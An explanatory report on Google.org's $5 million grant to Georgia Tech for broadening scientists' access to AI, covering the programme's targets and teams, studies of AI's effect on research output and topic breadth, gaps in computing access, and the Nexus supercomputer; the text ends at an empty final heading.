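# Google.org's $5 million commitment to Georgia Tech for wider access to AI in science

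## What did Google.org promise Georgia Tech, and what did Georgia Tech promise in return?

On 9 October 2026 the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), a public research university in Atlanta, announced a $5 million commitment from Google.org to help scientists across the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) in their research. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, will fund a three-year programme in which Georgia Tech builds AI tools that other scientists can reuse, gives grants to research projects, provides technical help to research teams and trains researchers. According to Georgia Tech (2026), many researchers lack the computing power, tools or training to use AI, and a tool that works on one computing system often fails on another.

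Providers usually measure computing power, or compute, in hours of use of specialised chips. Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which come mainly from Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which outside users normally rent through Google Cloud, the company's business of renting out computers over the internet. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, also pays for shared supercomputers that academics can use.

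Many of the programme's tools will be workflows, which are chains of computing steps, from raw data to result, packaged so that someone else can run them again. Apache Airavata, an open-source project whose software the Georgia Tech team helps to write, lists among its users a project that builds brain models from large public databases and brain atlases. To repeat such work from a published description, a neuroscientist would have to find the data, install the right versions of several programs and work out the order of the steps. With a workflow, the neuroscientist can start with a working version and change only the data or the question.

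### The money

Georgia Tech has received $2.25 million for the first year, although its headline gives the full $5 million. The university describes this payment, 45% of the total, as the start of the overall commitment. The remaining $2.75 million averages $1.375 million for each of the two later years. This schedule would suit a project that has to hire people and build its tools before anyone can use them, but neither side has explained it or said how the remainder will be split between the second and third years.

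Neither side appears to have published any conditions on the remaining $2.75 million. Funders who pay in instalments often want to see progress before sending the next one, and "commitment" can mean anything from a binding contract to a firm intention. Without the grant agreement, it is safest to treat $2.25 million as certain and the rest as likely.

A day earlier, in a joint announcement with Emory University, Georgia Tech (2026) had put its own investment in AI at more than $575 million. Google.org's $5 million commitment is less than 1% of that.

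### The targets

In return, Georgia Tech has set itself these targets for the three years:

- at least 15 AI research tools and workflows that scientists can share and reuse
- grants to 15 research projects, five a year
- technical support for about 30 more research teams across the country
- training for more than 300 researchers and faculty members in the use of AI for research and teaching
- 25 to 30 institutions actively using the shared tools by the end

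It also says that the programme will focus on institutions that have historically had less access to powerful computing.

Most of these targets are within Georgia Tech's control. If it has the staff and money, it can write 15 tools, award 15 grants and hold enough workshops to reach 300 people. The number of institutions using the tools depends on people elsewhere, and Georgia Tech says only that it "expects" this result. This target is also the most informative, because it is the only one that measures use. A tool can exist without anyone running it, and a professor can attend a training course without changing how they work. However, Georgia Tech has not defined "actively using". One doctoral student who runs a workflow twice a year might be enough for an institution to qualify, or it might need several laboratories that depend on the tools every week.

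The programme will also fund 15 projects and support about 30 other teams. If these 45 or so groups come from 25 to 30 different institutions and use the shared tools, the programme will meet its target without reaching anyone else. That would still be worthwhile, since the programme is meant for scientists who need help, but it would be weak evidence that the tools can spread without help from Georgia Tech's staff.

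Georgia Tech lists computing power among the things researchers lack, but it doesn't promise a specific amount, in chip-hours or in dollars. It says the programme will build on Nexus, its new NSF-funded AI supercomputer, and will connect researchers with "Google's advanced AI computing technology". That phrase most naturally suggests Google's TPUs, but Georgia Tech never uses the term, and the phrase could also refer to the GPUs that Google Cloud rents out or to Google's own AI models.

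The other is the focus on institutions with little past access. Georgia Tech has not said what share of the grants, support or training places will go to them, so the programme could meet every target while working mostly with large, well-equipped universities. There is no particular reason to expect this, but no one could tell from the figures if it happened.

### The reasons each side gave

Google.org and Georgia Tech both make wider access central to their case. Tim Lieuwen, Georgia Tech's executive vice president for research, argues that AI may reshape how science is done and that the change "should not be limited to a small number of researchers or institutions". His solution is to provide tools, training and reusable infrastructure to institutions across the country.

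Sepi Hejazi Moghadam, who heads Foundations of Science at Google.org, sees a greater opportunity in changing "the underlying economics of scientific discovery" than in making individual researchers faster. The change would come from opening leading AI models and capabilities to far more researchers, whatever the size of their institution or its past funding. Hejazi Moghadam calls Georgia Tech a "lighthouse institution", presumably meaning one that others will follow, but does not say whether Google.org considered any other university.

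The two agree about whom the programme should reach but emphasise different things. Tools, training and infrastructure can outlast a grant if someone maintains them. Leading AI models mostly belong to companies, including Google, and scientists generally pay for them per use. None of Georgia Tech's targets concerns access to such models, so it's unclear whether Hejazi Moghadam was describing part of the programme or a broader hope for it.

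### IDEaS and ARTISAN

Two bodies at Georgia Tech will lead the work. One is the Institute for Data Engineering and Science (IDEaS), which brings together researchers, companies and government around large-scale data analysis and teaches students and people already in work. IDEaS and the University of North Carolina's Renaissance Computing Institute co-direct the South Big Data Innovation Hub, which serves 16 Southern states and the District of Columbia and is one of four regional hubs that the NSF set up. Georgia Tech does not mention this role in connection with the Google.org money, but the hub could provide useful contacts at universities that seldom use supercomputers. IDEaS also works with Amazon's cloud business, and at the end of September 2026 they launched a course for people in health research.

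The second body is the Center for AI in Science and Engineering (ARTISAN), which IDEaS runs jointly with the College of Computing. It grew out of a long effort to bring a national supercomputer to the campus. To get NSF funding for such a machine, a university has to show that it has the expertise, buildings and experience to run one, and Georgia Tech had never hosted one. In 2017, according to Georgia Tech, the computer scientist Srinivas Aluru assembled a group of IDEaS faculty who won funding for Hive, a smaller machine that cost $5 million. Hive gave the university practice in building a supercomputer and connecting it to the NSF's national network.

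Aluru then worked with the university's research office and its computing-services group to hire specialists in national cyberinfrastructure, meaning the computers, networks, software and support staff that scientists at many institutions share. Those specialists became ARTISAN and wrote the proposal for Nexus. Georgia Tech still described the centre as "new" in July 2025, when the NSF awarded $20 million for the machine.

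ARTISAN's director, Suresh Marru, also leads Nexus. Georgia Tech names no individual as head of the Google.org programme, so Marru's role in it is inferred from his directorship of ARTISAN. He previously did similar work at Indiana University, where he was deputy director of the Cyberinfrastructure Integration Research Center in 2021, according to his speaker's biography for the supercomputing conference SC21. He specialises in science gateways, which *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a paper on one such system, defines as browser-based access to computation, data and the tools of a particular field. A chemist can use a gateway to start a simulation on a distant supercomputer without learning how to operate the machine. In Georgia Tech's *A Nexus of Ideas* (2025), Marru complained that researchers often spend more time setting up experiments, managing data and getting jobs to run on remote machines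 than doing science.

The centre already runs several services of this kind. ARTISAN's home page, *Center for Artificial Intelligence in Science & Engineering*, lists a platform for building gateways (SciGaP), a system that connects researchers' workflows to large computers (CyberShuttle) and software that controls who may log in (Custos). The team page shows seven people, including a computational neuroscientist, a computational chemist and software engineers. Five of the seven also co-wrote *Cybershuttle*, a paper by Marru, Pierce and colleagues on the system of that name.

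Georgia Tech is giving the job to people who have done much of it before, which is a good reason to think the 15 tools will get built. But the team may not have enough capacity. All seven people on the team page list Nexus among their projects, a new national machine whose users also need support. Helping 45 groups of scientists and training 300 people would add a lot of work. Georgia Tech may well intend to hire with the Google.org money, but it has not said so.

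### Terms that neither side has published

The staffing question is one of several that the public record leaves open. A scientist, or a university deciding whether to take part, would also want to know:

- How to apply. Georgia Tech will fund five projects a year, but it has given no form, deadline or method of selection. It hasn't given a start date for the three years either.
- Who is eligible. "Less access to powerful computing" could refer to a university's size, its research budget or its lack of a supercomputer. Georgia Tech also places the 30 supported teams "across the country" without saying clearly whether the 15 funded projects must come from outside its own campus.
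- How the money divides between grants, salaries, training, computing and the university's overheads.
- Whether any of the $5 million is cloud credit, meaning prepaid use of Google's computers. Georgia Tech's wording suggests cash. In that case researchers' use of Google's machines might be a further gift, or the programme might buy it out of the grant, and some of the money would go back to Google.
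- Which institutions will take part. Georgia Tech has named none besides itself.
- What licence the tools will carry. Scientists will be able to "share and reuse" them, but only a licence settles whether a user may alter a tool or put it to commercial use.

Nobody has promised open licences, but the team's history makes them likely. Its Airavata and Custos projects are both open source, so anyone may copy and modify them, and Marru's staff page at Georgia Tech describes a strong personal commitment to open-source software.

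Press releases about grants often omit such details, and the omission need not be a sign of anything wrong. Google.org does publish more when it runs an open competition, such as its separate AI for Science challenge, from which 17 organisations will share $36 million (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). It posted the criteria for judging applications to that challenge. On the application page, *Google.org Impact Challenge*, it asked for projects that would either share their AI work under open-source licences or make later uses of AI possible. The Georgia Tech grant seems to have come from direct discussion instead. The photograph with the announcement shows the university's leaders visiting Google's headquarters in September 2026.

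No call for proposals for the 15 grants seems to have appeared in the eight weeks after the announcement, and there is no public way to apply yet. *Georgia Tech Academics Digest* (2026), from the fan site GT Jackets, repeated the announcement four days later and added no new terms. In late November, the IDEaS website's list of centres included ARTISAN but not a Google.org programme. Scientists can already apply for time on Nexus, because Georgia Tech has opened at least 90% of the machine to researchers nationwide through an NSF-funded review process (Georgia Tech, 2026).

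## How does AI change scientists' work, and which scientists cannot use it?

The programme makes sense only if AI helps the scientists who use it and many others want to use it but can't. Georgia Tech assumes both. Researchers have tested the first claim on tens of millions of papers and still disagree about cause and effect. The evidence for the second comes mostly from small surveys and counts of machines.

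### Papers, citations and careers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on scientists. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI rather than its development.

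To find those papers, the team trained a language model (BERT) to recognise them from their titles and abstracts. In the first of two training rounds, papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences served as examples of AI research, and a random sample of other papers served as counterexamples. The team then used this rough model to find other journals and conferences where more than 80% of papers looked like AI research, which gave them a cleaner set of examples for the second round. Twelve experts checked the result by labelling 220 papers from each discipline, with three experts reading each paper. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of real AI papers that the model identifies, and a perfect score is 1. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

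Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. AI papers drew an average of 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. Junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project, took an average of 7.33 years to become leaders if they used AI and 8.70 years if they did not. Teams on AI papers had an average of 1.33 fewer people, and juniors made up about two-thirds of the difference. AI may therefore speed up the careers of juniors who get onto a team while leaving fewer places for the rest.

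AI may not have caused this success, because a well-funded laboratory with good data and many collaborators is more likely to take up AI and would publish more even without it. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that the advantage remained. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

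The study's definition of an AI user is another problem. Scientists counted as AI users once they had published AI-augmented work, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. If AI papers were scattered at random among all papers at the study's overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI did nothing to raise their output. Real adoption isn't random, so this example can't show how much of the threefold gap comes from this definition, but it is a good reason not to conclude that AI triples a scientist's output.

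Following the same people over time should give a fairer test. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them). They looked for signs that authors had written their abstracts with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. After an author's first abstract with such signs, their output rose relative to that of similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use. The increase was 36% in an archive that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in biology and 60% in social science.

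The gains were largest for people who probably write in a second language, which fits the idea that LLMs save time on writing. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained between 43% and 89%, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption. The study counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which its detector flagged one of the author's abstracts. The month before therefore has no flagged abstract, and authors tend to post few papers or none in such months, so the comparison starts from unusually low output.

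Renault and colleagues calculated the size of the error for a simple case. Suppose an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, with an average of μ papers, and the detector flags each paper with probability *p*. Expected output in the month before the first flag is μ(1 − *p*). Later months return to the average, μ, so the author's output seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*) even though nothing has changed. If the detector flags 15% of papers, the false gain is about 18%.

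They then tried the method on real papers with a meaningless detector, which flagged abstracts containing ordinary words such as "data" or "find". The apparent gain was 0.37 on the study's logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.36 they got with an LLM detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, acknowledged the error but showed that it doesn't explain the whole association. In one new test, they identified LLM users from papers posted in 2023 and compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, while the same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data showed almost no change. This test has no control group, so a general rise in publishing could account for some of the increase. In another test, they compared LLM users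 with a group that included future users, which should understate any benefit, and found a gain of about 7%.

For these preprints, 7% to 25% is a more reasonable estimate than the original 36% to 60%, but it is still only a correlation. The data end in June 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates the gain in the social and behavioural sciences at about 15% in 2023, 37% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, although the 2025 figure depends partly on how closely AI users are matched with non-users.

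Scientists can write more papers without doing better science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written without an LLM, those with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review. Among LLM-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to get through. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, but it is now a poor one.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) examined more than a million publications and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with later citations. Papers that applied an existing AI model were especially likely to combine known ideas in unusual ways, while papers that modified a model for a particular problem introduced more new concepts. Georgia Tech's shared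 tools will probably support the first kind of work more, but the 15 funded projects might leave room for both.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) provides the best causal evidence, though on a narrower question. It describes a worldwide experiment in which randomly chosen scientists received AI-generated criticism of their manuscripts. The criticism led them to revise the manuscripts substantially, though not necessarily for the better, and to use AI tools more afterwards. Because the scientists were chosen at random, differences between them can't explain these effects.

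### Does wider use narrow science?

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects than other papers, which may be a drawback. They used a second language model to turn each paper into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area random batches of AI papers and of other papers covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less at the median. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

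The availability of data seems to be the main reason. The team found that AI work clustered in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no link to its uptake of AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suggest that many scientists work on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

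Other studies have found similar clustering. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, in most fields, the five most common topics make up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang had AI systems generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas and stayed closer to the literature the systems had started from.

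However, science as a whole doesn't seem to have narrowed much. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of topics in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the fall began long before ChatGPT. It also appeared to drop sharply in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of that drop disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases. Journals had been adding more of this standard text to every paper, such as licence notices and statements of who did what.

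These results are compatible. Hao and colleagues describe AI as shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their 4.63% figure is a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline over time. AI papers made up less than 1% of their sample, so they could be quite narrow without visibly affecting a whole discipline. The range of science shrinks only if narrow papers replace broader ones, not if scientists write them in addition to their usual work.

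That could change as AI papers become more common, and one study suggests it already has. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 and reports that AI at first widened the range of knowledge in medicine, then narrowed it.

A supporter of wider access could reply that new users bring new questions. If AI use is concentrated where data are plentiful, a scientist with unusual data, such as soil samples from one county or records from a rural clinic, could apply it in other areas. Some indirect evidence supports this. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM users cited more books, newer work and slightly less famous work than before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions evidence that AI can direct attention to neglected areas, and describes economic models in which less capable AI encourages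 small advances in familiar areas while sufficiently capable AI encourages more novel research. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) likewise treats the narrowing of research as evidence about current tools, and suggests that better tools may offset it, for example by varying their assumptions.

The reply is plausible, but Hao and colleagues sorted papers by method, not by the wealth of the author's university, so their results don't show whether newcomers would study the same topics as everyone else. Much probably depends on how the tools are designed. If a shared workflow runs only on a large public database, 25 institutions will use the same data. If it accepts whatever data a scientist already has, it is more likely to add variety.

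### What scientists need computing power for

Of the three things that Georgia Tech says researchers lack, computing power is the hardest to discuss in general, because scientists use AI in three ways with very different costs:

- **Querying a hosted model.** The scientist sends text, images or data over the internet to a model on a company's computers, and usually pays per use. An ordinary laptop is enough.
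- **Running an open model on one's own data.** Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. The scientist can then run the model on a local machine, which usually needs a GPU and someone who can set it up. This suits data that mustn't leave the building, such as patient records.
- **Training a model.** The scientist builds a model from scratch or adjusts an existing one with new data. Adjusting is normally much cheaper, but training from scratch can take many GPUs for weeks.

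Querying AI models has become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. At those prices, 100,000 such questions would have cost a scientist about $30,000 at the start of 2025 and $40 by the middle of 2026.

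Exactly how fast AI prices are falling is uncertain. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall at 47% a quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later.

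Test questions are also simpler than research. Scientists have to pay for failed attempts and spend time checking answers, and the money and time this takes may not fall as fast as the estimated price. The estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't apply to someone who always wants the newest model. Google.org's Sepi Hejazi Moghadam has expressed hope of opening leading AI models to far more researchers, but this year's abilities may still be expensive for some of them, even though last year's are now cheap for almost everyone.

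Scientists can't use hosted models for some work, even if they can afford them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, points out that researchers have no access to the inner workings of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which rules out some kinds of AI research. It adds that sensitive or protected data are very hard to share between institutions.

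Open models avoid both problems, and they have become easier to run. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU, like those in gaming computers, trailed the leading models by a year or less on several tests, so a laboratory with one good desktop computer can do a lot. Larger models and very large datasets still require data-centre chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and remain in short supply, according to a November 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

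Training a model from scratch still takes a lot of computing time. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a social science competition in which teams used survey answers and official records on a whole population to predict who would have a child. The teams that worked with the official records shared about 1,200 GPU-node hours (a node is one computer, which may hold several GPUs). One team wanted to turn the records into text and train its own model on them. That took around 4,000 node hours, or more than five months of nonstop use of one machine, and the team could not get that time until after the deadline.

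The price of computing has also fallen much more slowly than the price of AI answers. Roodman and Bye put the difference at a factor of six. Answers have become cheaper partly because better models do more with the same chips, which helps scientists who query a model far more than those who need to train a new one. Money is quickly becoming a minor obstacle for scientists who can use a hosted model, but what they can do still depends on access to GPUs if they have to train their own.

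### Who has the chips?

Surveys of AI researchers have found large differences in access to computing power. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 researchers in universities and companies who work on language and AI reported how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen of them had 86% of the total, while 62% of the group had fewer than eight GPUs each.

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in universities what computing resources they could use for their experiments. The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. Most relied on machines at their own institution, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

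These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but there seems to be no newer survey. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still used the 2024 results in November 2026. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic chat groups, so their sample may not be typical. More importantly for Georgia Tech, the respondents to both surveys study AI, so neither survey would show whether a marine biologist who wants to count fish in video footage needs far less computing power or has no GPU at all.

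In newer work comparing institutions, Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, those officially classified as the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of users of shared national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. R1 universities employ a large share of the country's active researchers, so these figures don't prove that anyone was shut out. They do show that offering the resources to everyone hasn't spread their use evenly.

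There are also large gaps among R1 universities. The NSF's EPSCoR programme aims to strengthen research in certain states, many with large rural populations. Median spending on computing research was $6.1 million a year at R1 universities in those states and $14.9 million at R1 universities elsewhere. Across computing departments that award PhDs, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Allen and Taufer found little systematic data on regional and mainly undergraduate colleges, which are likely to have the fewest resources.

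Germany has better figures on this kind of gap. According to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026), 55 of 64 universities have their own computing cluster, compared with 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences, which focus on practical and vocational degrees. Ten of the 87 clusters are reserved for particular research groups, so scientists may be unable to use a cluster at their own institution, but some institutions without a cluster share one through a regional network. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) likewise found GPUs concentrated at a few institutions.

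The number of computing clusters is only a rough guide to who can use AI. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) used the presence of a cluster as its measure of computing power for AI, but notes that clusters also run ordinary simulations. Only 15 of the 87 German clusters consist entirely of GPU-centred machines.

More computing power helps some research, but it doesn't guarantee good results. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of work on large, general-purpose AI models, institutions with more processing speed tended to publish more papers and receive more citations per paper. The number of GPUs was a weaker predictor. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers from leading conferences on language and AI.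 Most scientists outside AI will never train a large general-purpose model, so they probably gain less from extra chips than the researchers in either study.

Even when computing is free, researchers usually have to spend time applying for it, learning how the system works and waiting in a queue. Allen and Taufer make a similar point about research funding, arguing that time is scarce as well as money. They note that wealthy universities employ staff to help with proposals, while a professor at a small college may have to write one alone between classes.

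### Tools and training

Many scientists have AI tools available but know little about them. Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"* reports on a survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley in August 2025. On average, only 11% had heard of each specialised research tool in the survey. About 70% used a free tool, although 48% had access to a paid one. This suggests that building 15 more tools will achieve little unless people hear about them and can see what they are for.

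Access varies by employer. In the same survey, 58% of researchers in companies said their organisation provided AI tools, compared with 40% of researchers overall, according to Knowledgespeak.

Trying an AI tool is also much easier than making it part of one's research. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites a survey of 1,260 social scientists that the AI company Anthropic ran in February and March 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run programs with some independence. Some of the others may have no use for an agent, but those who lack the skill or confidence to use one may be missing the larger benefit, because an agent can carry out much of an analysis.

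In the Wiley survey, 57% of researchers named a lack of guidelines and training as a main barrier to using AI more, according to Research Information. The figure was lower in companies, at 44%. Only 41% of researchers felt that their organisation gave them enough support. Wiley put guidelines and training together, so the survey doesn't show how many people want a course and how many just want to know what their journal or university allows. As a publisher, Wiley also has an interest in the answers, since 73% of respondents looked to publishers for clear rules.

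A separate survey, described in 190researchblog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, covered these obstacles one by one. Three were nearly tied at the top: doubts about what the law allows, at 17.6%, not knowing enough, at 17.4%, and trouble getting hold of the right tools, at 16.6%. All three figures are much lower than Wiley's 57%, which shows how much the wording of a question matters. The survey also tested whether people could write an instruction that would let an AI model identify a visual phenomenon. Only 21% succeeded, and those with training did better.

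This evidence is too weak to rank the three barriers with confidence. Even the United Kingdom, with its large research system, is only now getting a national survey of AI in research, which RAND Europe will run, according to its *AI in research*. But falling prices will immediately help scientists who can already write a good query, and will do almost nothing for those who don't know which tool to use or whether the rules allow it. Georgia Tech's emphasis on tools, training and technical support therefore looks sensible, because the market is least likely to solve those problems by itself.

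Georgia Tech's list does not include data. When Google.org set up an earlier $20 million fund for AI in science, Google named large shared datasets among the things scientists need, alongside funding, computing power and expertise from other fields. Its example was the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that made possible AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, which suggests that a lack of data is a serious barrier. A scientist in a field without such a collection could have a GPU, the right software and a week of training, and still have too little data for AI to be much use.

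## What computers will the programme open to researchers?

The programme would let researchers run AI on Nexus, Georgia Tech's new supercomputer, and on some form of Google computing that neither side has specified. Any eligible US researcher can apply to use Nexus without joining the programme, and neither side has said that the Google.org money will reserve any time on it. So for Nexus, the programme would mainly add software that makes the machine easier to use and people who can help scientists get started.

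### From Hive to Nexus

Georgia Tech learned to run a shared supercomputer on Hive, a $5 million machine that was already old when the university won the money for Nexus. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech is building a $20 million AI supercomputer* (2025), Srinivas Aluru, who led the effort to bring a national machine to the campus, put the average useful life of such a system at five years. Hive had been running for longer than that, and Georgia Tech planned to retire it once Nexus was ready. According to Georgia Tech, its computing-services group, PACE, operated Hive and will also do much of the work of running Nexus. That should take some of the load off ARTISAN's small team.

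The money for Nexus came from a National Science Foundation (NSF) competition whose terms still shape how the machine works. NSF's *Advanced Computing Systems & Services* (2024) offered one to three awards of $10 million to $20 million each for computers that would serve researchers across the country. Georgia Tech's partner was the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, whose National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) already ran several academic machines. They won $20 million, the maximum award, in July 2025.

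Winners can't budget that money for user support or running costs. The NSF covers those separately and expects them to total no more than 15% of the purchase cost each year, or $3 million for a $20 million machine. Google.org's $5 million averages about $1.67 million a year, so it probably couldn't keep Nexus running even if that were its purpose. By September 2025 the NSF had raised its funding for Nexus to just under $24 million, according to HigherGov's *Category I*, a copy of the award record. The extra $4 million may be for running costs, but the record doesn't include a reason for the increase.

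Applicants also had to plan to open their machine within 12 months of the award. Georgia Tech expected to finish in spring 2026 but opened Nexus on 12 October, three days after the Google.org announcement and more than 15 months after the award began. It doesn't seem to have explained the delay. The programme probably suffered little harm, since Nexus opened at about the same time as Google.org's first payment arrived.

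The end date of the NSF award matters more to the programme. NSF's *Category I*, a later copy of the record, gives 30 June 2027, but a three-year programme that started in late 2026 would run until late 2029. The NSF has already extended the award by a year, and its rules allow up to five years, so it will probably extend it again. Even so, the programme relies on a machine whose future Google.org doesn't control.

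### What each part of the machine is for

Nexus is about the size of 12 refrigerators and was expected to use as much electricity as a thousand average homes. Georgia Tech's Nexus portal lists 464 Nvidia GPUs of two kinds.

The more powerful GPU is the B200. Nexus has 128 of them, eight in each of 16 nodes, or separate computers. They are meant for training large models that don't fit in one chip's memory. The software splits such a model across many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. Within a node, a dedicated switch lets the eight GPUs pass data to one another directly. Between nodes, the network carries up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second.

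Each B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so a node has about 1,440 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it can run on one B200. Training it in the usual way takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores a correction and running averages for each one. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, or most of a node's memory, not counting the data that pass through the model.

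The other 336 GPUs are RTX PRO 6000s, in 42 nodes of eight. They are for adjusting existing models, running finished models on new data, running simulations and analysing data. Each GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with about 40 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. Most users of the programme's shared workflows will probably need these chips more than the B200s, because they will apply models that others have trained.

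In June 2026, ACCESS's *GATech GPU cluster (Nexus)* listed only 304 of these smaller GPUs, in 38 nodes. ACCESS is the NSF-funded service through which US researchers apply for time on national academic computers. The page still described the machine as "coming soon", and Georgia Tech's figure of 336 is newer, so it is more likely to be right.

All the nodes share 10.8 petabytes (10.8 million gigabytes) of flash storage. Flash supplies data much faster than spinning disks, so the expensive GPUs spend less time waiting for it. Each node also has more than 30 terabytes of its own flash for the files its current jobs are using.

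Under Georgia Tech's 2025 plans, the machine would have a top speed of 14.5 petaflops in double precision and over 400 petaflops in the lower precision that AI uses. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits, and many physical simulations need it because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models can use much less precise numbers, so the same chips can do far more calculations per second for them. The smaller figure is therefore more relevant to scientists who run simulations. The portal doesn't list a speed for the finished machine.

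Nexus seems to have less memory than planned. In July 2025 Georgia Tech expected it to have 330 terabytes, but the portal lists 116. Adding the GPUs' own memory would bring the total to about 171, still about half the original figure. Georgia Tech hasn't explained the difference, and the earlier number may have included something else. AI jobs depend mainly on GPU memory, so any shortfall would matter most to scientists who need to hold a very large dataset in memory at once.

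### Using the machine

Most supercomputers run jobs in batches. A scientist submits a program, it waits in a queue, and the results appear hours or days later. Nexus works this way too, but scientists can also open a notebook (a web page that mixes code, notes and results) and test their code on a GPU as they write it. They can bring their software in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.

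Nexus can also host services that run all the time. This could be very useful to the programme, because a tool that 25 institutions rely on has to work whenever someone opens it, without waiting in a job queue. It also suits ARTISAN's experience with science gateways. Suresh Marru, who leads Nexus, said in a Georgia Tech article that the university plans to build AI into the system to automate routine tasks and suggest good ways to run a simulation.

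NCSA is helping to connect Nexus to Delta and DeltaAI, two NSF-funded systems in Illinois, so that researchers can move larger jobs to those systems.

At the opening, Georgia Tech mentioned only one outside researcher, Amanda Randles, a biomedical engineer at Duke University. Her team uses software called HARVEY to build "digital twins" of the human circulatory system, which simulate blood flow down to individual cells. With Nexus, the team can simulate much longer periods and study how blood flow changes with everyday activity. Such models might eventually help doctors monitor heart disease without invasive procedures.

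Randles's project is a good example of what a supercomputer can do, but not of the programme's intended users. Randles already works with large computing systems at a wealthy university, and Georgia Tech describes the project as simulation rather than AI. A first-time user from a small college would be a better example, but Georgia Tech hasn't named one yet.

### How a researcher gets time

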